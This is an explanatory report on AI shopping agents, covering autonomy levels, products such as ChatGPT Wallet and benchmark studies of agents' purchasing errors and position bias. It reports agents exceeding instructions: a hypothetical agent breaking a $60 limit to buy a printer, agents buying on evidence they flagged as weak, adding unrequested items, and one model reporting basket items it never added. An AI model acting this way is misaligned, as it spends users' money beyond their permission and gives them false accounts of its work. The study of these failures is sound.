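# Unintended outcomes of autonomous AI agents in consumer markets, and who is responsible for them

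## What it means to let an AI agent buy for you

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing an order, and not only by giving answers. Consumers use agents to search for products, compare offers and fill shopping baskets, but far fewer let them pay. Businesses use their own agents to answer customers and set prices. An agent's decisions come from training rather than written rules, so it sometimes does things that neither its user nor its designer intended. It may order the wrong product or pay too much. Someone then has to bear the loss, and as many as six parties may have been involved in the purchase.

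### Agents and fixed rules

When a household runs out of printer ink, a fixed rule can order another cartridge of the same model from the same shop. Such rules go wrong too. For example, this one will keep ordering ink after the owner has thrown the printer away. But anyone who reads the rule can tell in advance what it will do, and if the shop has no cartridges left, the rule orders nothing.

Now suppose the owner asks an agent to reorder ink and spend at most $60. The agent has to work out which printer the household owns, which cartridges fit it, whether delivery counts towards the $60, and what to do if no shop has the ink. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, draws this contrast in its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). Traditional automation follows predefined steps, while an agent may judge from context when to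 act, when to ask for confirmation and how to balance competing goals.

Nobody writes those judgements down beforehand. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains where they come from. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a text. They then adjust it, for instance by training it to produce outputs that human evaluators would score highly or that fit a list of principles. The system may also receive hidden instructions along with whatever the user types. The finished system works towards goals, but it consists of hundreds of billions of numerical parameters, and no engineer can point to the line that made it choose one cartridge over another. Hadfield and Koh compare designing an agent to drafting a contract. Neither a contract nor a specification of rewards covers every contingency, so although agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they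 are optimizing". A shopper's instruction, such as "Reorder ink, at most $60", also leaves out most of what the shopper would mention if asked.

The boundary between agents and rule-based software is not sharp. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA and the UK regulators for finance, data protection and communications, counts a service as an agent if it takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, whatever technology it runs on (*The Future of Agentic AI*, 2026). A chatbot that only looks up prices doesn't meet that definition, but an agent may contain rule-based parts. A shopping product can also limit a learned system with a fixed rule. If the payment system blocks anything above $60, that cap applies whatever the agent has concluded about the ink.

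### How much the agent may do alone

An agent's autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person's approval. For shopping, a scale of five levels is enough.

| Level | What the agent does alone | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Finds and recommends a cartridge | Chooses, orders and pays |
| Fills the basket | Puts the cartridge in a shop's basket | Checks the basket and pays |
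| Buys after confirmation | Prepares the whole order and places it once the user agrees | Approves that particular order |
| Buys within limits | Chooses and pays, provided the order stays under $60 | Sets the limits beforehand |
| Pursues a standing goal | Keeps the household in ink, including when to buy and from whom | Sets the goal and deals with exceptions |

The DRCF's more general scale runs from the "tool", which does only what the user asks in the moment, to the "assistant", then the "operator", which completes a bounded job once authorised, then the "collaborator" and finally the "autonomous actor". In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and described the two highest levels as still largely theoretical.

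The largest step for a consumer is from confirming each purchase to letting the agent buy within limits. The user then no longer sees the particular product and price before money moves, but approves only a description and leaves the agent to decide which purchases fit. Confirmation protects only people who read what is on the screen, though, and the CMA warns that users who delegate regularly may defer too readily and become worse at spotting errors. An agent that checks every step also saves its user little time. Hadfield and Koh treat the point at which an agent stops filling gaps and defers to a person as a design choice, which in practice is largely made by the provider.

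The CMA's paper describes an invented case near the top of the scale. A consumer signs up to a service whose agent watches prices, negotiates offers, cancels unused subscriptions and switches broadband or insurance supplier, within limits the consumer has set. It alerts the consumer before any high-impact or irreversible decision.

### What companies offer in late 2026

In March 2026, real products were much less autonomous than that. The CMA found that businesses had deployed agents mainly where they could tightly control scope and oversight, such as in customer service, sales workflows and internal processes, and that they often passed cases on to people. Consumers encountered agents as customer-service systems, or as early shopping agents that could search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation. The CMA considered fully autonomous personal agents highly uncertain.

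OpenAI scaled back one prominent project that same month. In September 2025 it had introduced Instant Checkout, which let US users of its ChatGPT assistant buy from Etsy sellers inside the chat, with merchants on the shop-software company Shopify to follow, as TechInformed reported. Few sellers joined. Shopify's president told investors on 3 March that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Merchants also disliked the fee, which Fortune (2026) put at 4% of each transaction. On 24 March, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had lacked flexibility. Merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. According to its documentation, OpenAI still offered Instant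 Checkout to approved partners, but for most shoppers ChatGPT had gone back to suggesting products rather than buying them.

By the autumn, companies were again letting agents place orders. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) describes a change that Shopify made to all its online stores on 28 September. Agents working inside a shopper's browser could already search a store and fill a cart. They can now also change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. The change took effect without any action by merchants, and Shopify's documentation describes no way to opt out.

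OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, starting with US subscribers to its Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The wallet gives the agent a payment token instead of the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Both the Shopify and OpenAI products therefore let an agent buy only after the user confirms.

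Some niche products also let agents buy within limits. In July the payments company MoonPay launched PayBox, a wallet that users fill from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. An agent running on ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can then spend from it on plain-English instructions, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI intends to move in the same direction and expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, product categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle (2026).

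Retailers are split on whether to allow AI agents on their sites, and Amazon blocks outside agents, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported in October. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent automated visitors that openly identified themselves to 555 merchant sites. The visitors could not read even the home page at 105 of the sites, including 29% of the retail sites. An agent can avoid some of these barriers by working inside its user's ordinary browser without announcing itself, but whether it may do so is legally unsettled. One retailer won a temporary court order against a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts without identifying itself, but a US appeals court set the order aside in August 2026.

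Consumers rarely let AI agents complete purchases. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic (2026), *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23% trust it to handle transactions.

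The caution looks reasonable. Wahba also describes a test in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. The test covered only three products, and because it counted suggestions as successes, the share of trips that ended in a suitable purchase may have been lower. Visa has a commercial interest in agents that pay, which would favour a higher score than the one it published.

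### Who takes part

The user is the consumer a buying agent acts for. The provider is the company that offers the agent to the user, and the model developer is the company that built the underlying model. One company can be both. The seller supplies the goods or services, whether people or agents act for it. A platform, such as a marketplace or a company that runs shop software, connects users and sellers and strongly influences what an agent can reach. Payment firms (card networks, banks, wallet companies) move the money.

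One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, provides the agent and, with its wallet, handles part of the payment. In other arrangements, the roles are split among companies. A person who uses Claude with PayBox gets the agent from Anthropic, the wallet from MoonPay and the goods from a shop that may have dealt with neither. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that buyers using Instant Checkout confirmed their delivery details and paid inside ChatGPT, while retailers handled fulfilment, returns and customer support. A buyer with a complaint about something ChatGPT had recommended would therefore have taken it to the retailer. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that under the partnership Visa and OpenAI announced in June, Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks,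 which are reversals of card payments after a dispute.

The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split among the model's developer, the company that builds a system on it and the business that deploys it. Besides these companies behind the agent, a purchase also involves a seller, a payment firm and usually a platform.

### Unexpected and unintended outcomes

An unexpected outcome is one that the person concerned did not foresee, whether or not it is bad. An agent that finds the right ink for $30 at a shop its user has never heard of produces an unexpected but harmless outcome. An unintended outcome is one that goes against what the user or the designer wanted, though some people may expect it. For example, a provider that has tested its agent may know that some share of orders will go wrong, without knowing which ones.

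It also matters whose intention the outcome goes against. The ink order could go wrong in four ways that illustrate this. In each, the user has asked the agent to reorder ink and spend at most $60.

- **A.** The agent buys ink for the wrong printer, at $55.
- **B.** The ink is out of stock, and the agent buys a new printer for $240.
- **C.** The agent buys counterfeit ink after a false listing.
- **D.** The agent pays $58 for ink sold elsewhere at $35, because the provider earns a commission.

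Nobody intended A or B. A hurried person could also buy the wrong cartridge. Buying a printer is stranger, and a fixed reordering rule could never have done it. A new printer does serve the goal of a household that can print, so the agent followed one reading of the goal and broke an explicit limit to do it. In C, the dishonest seller intended the outcome, but the user and the provider did not. In D, only the user did not intend the outcome. The agent did what its provider built it to do and followed the instruction literally, but the user is $23 worse off and may never find out.

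The CMA groups the risks of consumer agents under seven headings. A and B belong under errors and reliability. D falls under the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" and steers people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. Counterfeit ink has no heading, though the authority mentions fraud when it discusses weak systems for proving identity. The remaining headings are bias and discrimination, over-reliance, collusion between pricing agents, lock-in to one company's system, and data protection and security. The list is based more on reasoning and industry commentary than on measured harm, which is unsurprising given how few agents were buying anything in March. The authority has also published guidance for businesses that use agents. The safeguards in its invented case include liability when an agent acts outside the customer's instructions, which plainly describes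 B but fits D badly, because D breaks no instruction.

The effect of agents' mistakes on a market also depends on whether they cancel out. Hadfield and Koh point out that if each consumer is small and agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want. Orders for the wrong cartridges might be mistakes of this kind. If agents systematically favour certain marketplaces, or if third parties can manipulate them, the mistakes no longer cancel and prices stop reflecting what people want. A commission that biases every order from a popular agent would cause mistakes of this second kind.

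The amount of autonomy the user has granted affects which of the four versions get through. Someone asked to confirm the order would probably notice a $240 printer. A wrong cartridge number is easier to miss, counterfeit ink can look genuine on the screen, and $58 seems fine to anyone who hasn't checked another shop. A $60 cap in the payment system would stop only version B.

Even a spending limit can be hard for an agent to apply. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe an agent with a fixed budget for a three-night stay at a resort. The resort's page gave a nightly rate and stated that it included a mandatory charge, but did not mention tax. Even after reading everything on the page for those dates, the agent could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget. Of 330 online merchants that the researchers assessed by automatic rules, only 18 published enough information to determine the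 full price. If such an agent books anyway and the bill exceeds the limit, a signed mandate (a cryptographically signed record of what the user allowed) could prove what the limit was. However, the only record of the terms on the page at the time of booking would be the agent's own.

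## How a request turns into the wrong purchase

In December 2025 an AI agent bought an Anthropic employee a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, an office market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings for them. Claude had interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the interviews did not always bring out much detail. Once trading began, nobody could step in. In a footnote, Anthropic rejects this set-up as a model for real-world use.

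The agent had predicted its user's taste accurately. Apparently, the only thing it didn't know was that he already had the snowboard at home, which it could have learned by asking him.

Other orders can go wrong because the user never mentions a need, or mentions it early and the agent loses track of it. The agent may also guess wrongly about the user, misread the product, or place the order when it should have asked first. Most of the evidence comes from tests with simulated shoppers, so it is a better guide to where agents fail than to how often real orders go wrong.

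### Needs that the user does not state

In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) built 662 shopping tasks from real Amazon products and reviews. About 60% of the requirements are in the shopper's opening request. Another 20% are in a saved profile that the agent has to look up, and the agent can learn the last 20% only by asking the right question. In one task, the shopper asks for a wireless charger and describes the phone and the kind of stand. The profile gives the colour as black, and the agent learns that the charger needs USB only if it asks about connections. The agent has up to 100 steps to search, read reviews and question the shopper, and must then recommend a single product. It passes if it picks the intended product or another that meets every requirement.

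The seven models passed between 19.5% and 57.1% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second with 47.0%. Passing is a strict standard because a task has ten requirements on average. GPT-5.4 met 81% of all requirements but passed fewer than half the tasks. Some shoppers would keep a charger that misses one requirement in ten, but probably not if the missed requirement is a plug that fits.

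Every model did worse on requirements that were not in the opening request. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, 69.8% of those in the profile, and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Nearly all the models opened the profile, so Du and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble using the information rather than finding it.

Asking early did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task, almost immediately. Opus 4.6 asked only 0.3 questions per task, yet it met 68.6% of the requirements that depended on a question. It must have met many of them by luck. For example, one of the charger's hidden requirements was an average rating of at least 3.5 stars, which many chargers have anyway. A correct purchase is therefore weak evidence that the agent knew what the user wanted. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, checked for this. Agents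 built on four models reached the right result in 78 of 112 runs with ambiguous requests, and the researchers reviewed those 78 to see whether the agent had enough information when it selected the item.

Shoppers can also describe what they need without naming it. The charger's buyer asks for an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", meaning micro USB. The seven models averaged 51.8% on tasks with at most one such hint and 27.2% on tasks with three or more. Adding plainly worded requirements did not make the tasks harder, so a long, explicit shopping list may be safer to delegate than a short request full of hints.

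### Needs that the agent loses along the way

Real shoppers change their minds, which the charger task leaves out. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play customers who reveal their needs gradually, change their budget and reject suggestions. The catalogue held 3.28 million real products. Another model scored each of the shopping assistant's replies, and each whole session, from 0 to 2. General-purpose models averaged 1.08 for replies but only 0.80 for sessions. GPT-5, the best of them, scored 1.45 for replies and 1.20 for sessions.

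The reply and session scores use different criteria, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. The separate session scores are more informative. The models asked fairly good clarifying questions, averaging 1.37, but did poorly at keeping track of what the customer had revealed (0.78) and at adjusting when a constraint changed (0.67).

Changed constraints cause the most problems when several products depend on one another. If a customer equipping a kitchen cuts the budget after choosing two of three appliances, the agent has to reconsider those two as well. Sessions that required such re-planning ended in a sound purchase decision 48% of the time, compared with 72% for explicit requests for a single item.

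Providers can reduce this kind of forgetting without waiting for a better model. Yang and colleagues built a system that records the customer's current constraints and marks earlier choices as out of date when a constraint changes. It also controls when the agent searches, recommends or asks, and checks product claims against the catalogue. The system raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 55% to 71%, and further training raised it to 82%. Removing only the record of constraints from the finished system lowered the rate to 61%, so the record accounts for a good part of the gain.

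### Wrong guesses, misread products and overfilled baskets

An agent may also fill a gap in its knowledge of the user with something it found in the shop. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, found this problem in an agent they built to review its own questions before asking them. The agent blocked useful questions because it treated options on product pages, such as a larger size, as preferences the shopper had expressed. When the researchers required a real reason for blocking each question, the shopping score of three models rose by 5.2 points out of 100.

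Agents also make errors because product information is hard to find or missing. In the tests by Du and colleagues, the models did worst on requirements they could check only in customer reviews, such as whether a charger's angle adjusts. The best model met about two thirds of these and the worst about one third. Often the agent never found the right passage. In 104 audited failures, the agent had retrieved some reviews of the product it recommended, but those reviews contained supporting evidence in only 28 cases. On live sites, the information may not exist. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues read four merchants' pages in depth, and all four left either the total price or a refund term undetermined.

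Some agents make up product details. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model had 100 shopping conversations with a simulated customer who wanted a particular basket of goods. Two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-30B, made unsupported claims about product attributes roughly a quarter of the time, compared with about 5% or 6% for the other six. In one conversation, GPT-OSS recommended liquorice twists as "slightly crunchy" although the catalogue called them chewy. The customer chose something else and ended up with the right basket, so a check of the final order would not have caught the false claim.

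The models produced exactly the right basket in 30% to 57% of conversations. Qwen3-30B made too few searches and other tool calls, ran out of turns in 63% of conversations, and sometimes reported adding items that it had not added. Qwen3.5-35B found more of what its customers wanted than any other model, but it also added too many items. One customer wanted 15 different products but got a basket of 28, including nine units of a product they wanted only one of.

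These failures vary widely in how much they harm the user. A shopper who gets no ink soon finds out and has lost only time. Surplus goods cost money only if nobody checks the basket before payment, so over-purchase becomes much more serious once an agent is allowed to buy on its own within limits.

Telling a weak model to ask more questions would not necessarily help. Qwen3-30B had the highest rate of failing to ask necessary questions (33.6%) and the highest rate of asking for information the customer had already given (22.2%). A language model scored the conversations, and when a second one rescored some of them, their scores agreed least on question-asking.

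### Whether newer models do better

None of these three benchmarks covers the strongest models of late 2026.

| Benchmark | Models tested | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3-30B | 19.5% to 57.1% of tasks passed |
| Yang and colleagues (general models) | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, two Qwen3.5 models | 38% to 71% of sessions successful |
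| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde | GPT-OSS 20B, two Gemma 4 models, five Qwen models | 30% to 57% of baskets exactly right |

Indirect evidence suggests that newer models would score higher. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks in which simulated users gave details only when asked. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.4 out of 100 and Grok 4.6 scored 66.0, while GPT-5.4, the runner-up among the models that Du and colleagues tested, scored 53.4. GPT-6 Astra also outscored GPT-5.4 when neither could ask questions, and being able to ask raised its score by 23 points, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4.

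Agents still struggle to find out what a shopper wants. In the shopping part of the same study, each simulated shopper withheld about seven requirements. With no limit on questions, the eight models uncovered only 31% of these requirements on average. The average includes several older models, but it suggests that asking too few questions is a bigger problem in shopping than asking unnecessary ones.

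### When an agent should ask

Let p be the chance that the purchase is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of asking. An agent that buys without asking exposes its user to an expected loss of (1 − p)L. An agent that asks costs the user c for certain and, if the answer settles the matter, avoids the loss. Buying without asking therefore pays only when

(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

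If the loss is $20 and the interruption costs 50 cents, p must exceed 97.5%. The table uses the same 50-cent cost for the ink order from the previous section.

| What a mistake would cost | L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Return postage for the wrong cartridge | $8 | 93.8% |
| A cartridge the shop won't take back | $55 | 99.1% |
| A printer the shop won't take back | $240 | 99.8% |

The formula depends only on the ratio of c to L. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes a shopping test in which each question uses up some of the shopper's patience (c) and a refused purchase uses up twice as much (L), so an agent should act once it is more than 50% sure. That threshold makes sense when the shopper can turn a product down at once, but it would be reckless when the agent is spending someone's money at a shop that refuses returns. An agent also has to know the return terms to estimate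 L, and the four merchants' pages show that this is not always possible.

Some questions burden the user more than others. Zhang and colleagues give every question a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it isn't worth asking, for example because the price is on the product page. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher penalty more tiring 75% of the time. Some models also gain far more per question than others. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

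The first question usually helps more than later ones. In the shopping tasks, models limited to one question kept 93% of the gain from unlimited questions, partly because a single message can cover several needs. In the customer-service tasks, they kept only 20% to 35%. A sensible shopping agent might therefore ask one well-chosen question by default, and more only when the possible loss is large.

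The formula assumes that the user knows the answer and that the agent can estimate p. It also ignores the option of buying nothing, which may be best when the user cannot be reached. It is still a useful check on any claim that an agent is accurate enough to buy without asking. For example, if an agent is right 90% of the time and a wrong purchase loses $20, buying without asking has an expected loss of $2 per order, while asking costs 50 cents.

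### Where people draw the line

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) ask how far an agent may go once it has found a product that seems suitable. The three possible answers are not to buy, to confirm first, and to buy automatically. Their test cases, based on real shoppers' reviews of clothes and on hotel reviews, start with everything in favour of the purchase. The item suits the user's taste, the product information settles the user's main concern, the shop accepts returns, the price is normal and there is no hurry. The researchers then change these conditions, usually one at a time. Fifteen people acted as the user and chose the furthest step they would let the agent take without asking.

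Even when everything favoured the purchase, people did not let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. In nearly all of those 37, they wanted it to confirm with them first. An agent that buys whenever it finds a good match would therefore exceed what many people allow.

Most of the conditions correspond to terms in the formula. Product information and taste affect p, while price and return terms affect L. Low stock raises c, because the item may be gone before the user answers, so under the formula the agent should ask less often. But when the product information was weak, people became more cautious if the item was about to sell out. They may have seen the low stock as sales pressure.

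The researchers gave the same cases to sixteen models under five standing instructions, ranging from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match". When the product information was missing or contradictory, every model held off buying under the most cautious instruction, but the models did so only about 60% of the time under the most permissive one. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held off nearly every time, while several smaller models almost never did.

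In most of these purchases, the model had information that weighed against buying. In 60% of the cases where a model bought on weak information, it had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting. The models also went ahead with 89% of purchases where the description indicated a poor match for the user's taste. Better estimates of p would not have helped here, because the agents did not act on the estimates they had.

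Shimizu and colleagues got better results by having a second, cheaper model check only whether the product information resolved the shopper's concern before each purchase. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper for confirmation. This stopped every purchase based on weak information. Under the most permissive instruction, the agent asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if it had confirmed every purchase. However, the researchers had deliberately written the gaps that the second model was checking for, and they did not test the method on live shops.

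Which purchases people would let an agent make automatically also varies by person and by kind of purchase. Participants allowed automatic purchases in half of their judgements about hotels but only a quarter of those about clothes. After 30 to 40 of a person's judgements, a simple statistical model could predict that person's further judgements with a median accuracy of 79%. For the one participant who judged every case, a model trained on the clothes judgements failed on the hotel ones. The participants were playing a role and spent no money, and nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement between them may be noise. But if any of it is real, a provider's single default will make the agent buy too freely for some users and interrupt others unnecessarily.

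### Spending caps

Models respond strongly to an explicit price limit. Shimizu and colleagues tested sixteen models and found that they bought in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above the limit. Even the models most inclined to buy stopped at that price. However, the researchers told the agent how the price compared with the limit, which live pages often leave unclear.

Below the limit, price made almost no difference to whether the models bought. Under the neutral and permissive instructions, they bought in 91% to 99% of cases whether the item cost 12% of the limit or 90%. An agent that behaves like these models would treat the two prices in version D of the ink example alike, because both are within budget.

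Caps also don't prevent small and repeated purchases. An agent with a $60 limit on each order can still place the same $55 order twice, so a cap needs to cover a period as well as a single transaction. A cap also limits only L and does not make an order more likely to be right. By the formula, an agent that may lose $60 on goods it cannot return must still be more than 99% sure before it buys without asking.

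### Confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt would almost certainly have prevented the snowboard purchase, because its owner would have recognised it. Whether an order binds the user can also depend on whether they had a chance to correct an error. Experiments can measure how well people use that chance.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including adding $12 of travel insurance and buying a $25 airport lounge pass, both of which most spending caps would allow.

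One group had to approve or reject every action. These participants blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, but roughly a third of them approved the insurance and a third approved the lounge pass. Some may have approved the insurance deliberately because they thought it was a good idea. Participants in this group spent about eight seconds on each decision, which is enough to read a short description but hardly enough to check whether a cartridge fits a printer.

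Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about spending money, which left most decisions until the agent acted. When prompted, 61% approved the insurance and 61% approved the lounge pass. The group blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions. Yan recruited part of the group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the results don't support the idea that people will be more careful about enforcing rules they wrote themselves.

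If users catch only a share q of mistakes when asked to confirm, asking saves q(1 − p)L, and the agent should buy without asking once p exceeds 1 − c/(qL). With q at 60%, the threshold in the $20 example falls from 97.5% to 95.8%. The case for asking therefore weakens as users check less carefully, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes and users miss more of them.

Repeated approval prompts may make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited, and in its simulation, extra approval requests first add protection and later reduce it. Participants in Yan's experiment finished the whole session in about eleven minutes. Neither study measures what happens after someone has been approving grocery orders for months.

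A provider could test whether its users still check orders before approving them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person catches them. A shopping service might occasionally show a basket with the wrong item and cancel the order before payment. If the user approves the basket, the approval prompts no longer offer much protection, and the service could lower the spending cap or require a closer check on expensive orders.

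The wording of the prompt matters too. Zhang and colleagues rate a question as valuable only if the task depends on the answer and only the user can supply it. "Order ink for $55?" fails that test in version A, because the price is fine and the user has no reason to suspect that the cartridge is wrong. "This fits the printer you bought in 2022. Do you still use it?" shows the user that the agent has assumed they still use that printer.

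## How agents choose between products

A search for ink may turn up eight cartridges that fit the printer but differ in maker, price and rating. A user who asked only for ink under $60 has given the agent no way to rank them, but it still picks one. Experiments since 2025 have shown that the pick depends partly on things users don't care about, such as a product's place on the page. These effects vary between models, so the same request can lead to a different purchase when the provider switches models.

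### Why a product's place on the page can matter

When an AI agent chooses between products, its software turns the page into text or a screenshot and sends it to a language model along with the user's request. The model then writes out its choice, often with some reasons. Anything in the input, including the order of the products, can influence what the model writes. By contrast, if a comparison site ranks products by a formula that uses only price and rating, a product's place on the page cannot affect its score.

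Position bias comes partly from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the other parts of a text as it processes each word. MIT News describes research in which additional layers of attention amplified the bias, because the model drew more often on earlier parts of the input. Training data can also introduce position bias. For example, buying guides often list the top pick first, so a model trained on many of them may treat the first product as the best. Position bias differs from accepting the first offer to arrive, because the agent has all the products available when it chooses.

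### How to isolate one influence

In a real shop, the product at the top of the page is often also the most popular, and it may have the most reviews and a badge. Sales records alone cannot show which feature attracted the agent. Researchers therefore build or alter the shop themselves and assign each feature at random. If a badge appears on a different product each time, and products sell better whenever they have it, the badge must be the cause.

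Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used this method in a mock shop called ACES. Each page showed eight real Amazon products, in two rows of four, from one of eight categories such as toothpaste or washing machines. They generated 500 pages per category. On every page they shuffled the products, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that only a few were left. The agent saw a screenshot and had to choose a product that would suit a typical person.

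The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score:

score = position + labels + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The probability that the agent chooses product j is then

P(j) = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products.

Adding an amount d to one product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(d). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product that the agent chooses 10% of the time without the label has odds of 1 to 9. With the label, the odds become 2.9 to 9, and the agent chooses it 24% of the time.

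### Position, labels and price

The table gives results for the three models that Allouah and colleagues studied most closely in the October 2025 version of their paper. The first two rows give the fitted model's results for eight identical products, each of which an unbiased agent would choose 12.5% of the time. The next three rows start from a product that the agent chooses 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
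|---|---|---|---|
| Best place on the page | Top row, second: 27% | Top row, first: 37% | Top row, third: 20% |
| Worst place on the page | Bottom row, first: 3% | Bottom row, third: 4% | Bottom row, second: 6% |
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row makes up for | 113% | 91% | 17% |

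All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed, so a shop cannot offer sellers one "top" place that works for every agent. The "Sponsored" label somewhat reduced a product's sales at any given position, but an advertisement may still pay for itself if it moves the product up a row, at least with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" label gives the platform that awards it considerable power.

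Being in the top row could also affect version D of the ink example, in which the agent pays $58 for ink sold elsewhere at $35. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset a price difference larger than this one (66%), so either model might choose a $58 cartridge in the top row over a comparable $35 one below it.

If both listings were for the same cartridge, the agent would probably choose correctly. In a separate test, one product was 10% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it every time, and GPT-4.1 missed it in about 1% of trials. Small differences in rating caused more errors. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one in 29% of trials. Position seems to matter most when products differ in several ways and none is clearly the best, as is the case in most shopping.

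Some agents identified the cheapest product but gave odd reasons for not choosing it, such as that its price was a display error or that they preferred the "standard" price. A user who read such an explanation might spot the mistake, but a preference for products in the top row is harder to detect because the agent can always cite a real advantage of the product it picked.

The agents still favoured certain positions when the researchers replaced the page with a text list of product data. Claude Sonnet 4 had about a 30% chance of choosing one of eight identical products when it was listed first, and a 4% chance when it was listed last. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, though less strongly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third. Labels had an even larger effect than on the page. "Overall Pick" raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model,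 and "Sponsored" cut it to 1.8% with GPT-4.1. Shops that build data feeds for agents will still have to decide which product to list first.

Instructions reduced some of these effects. Telling agents that viewed screenshots to ignore position did not significantly change the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Saying that the user was price-sensitive made all three models respond several times more strongly to price and removed nearly all of the "Overall Pick" label's effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but some position bias remained. A user who asks for "the cheapest cartridge that fits" therefore removes much, but not all, of the room for irrelevant influences.

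These three models are now old. In their December 2025 revision, Allouah and colleagues report that agents have improved on simple tests with one clearly best choice, but that strong position biases remain and vary across providers and model versions. A poster on the work by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues shows the same penalty for sponsored products and the same reward for endorsed ones in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

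The mock shop also greatly simplifies shopping. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the agent does not scroll, read reviews or go back and forth between products, and that it knows nothing about the user. A real agent with a purchase history and a detailed request would have more information on which to base its choice, so a product's position should matter less.

### Bestsellers that change with the model

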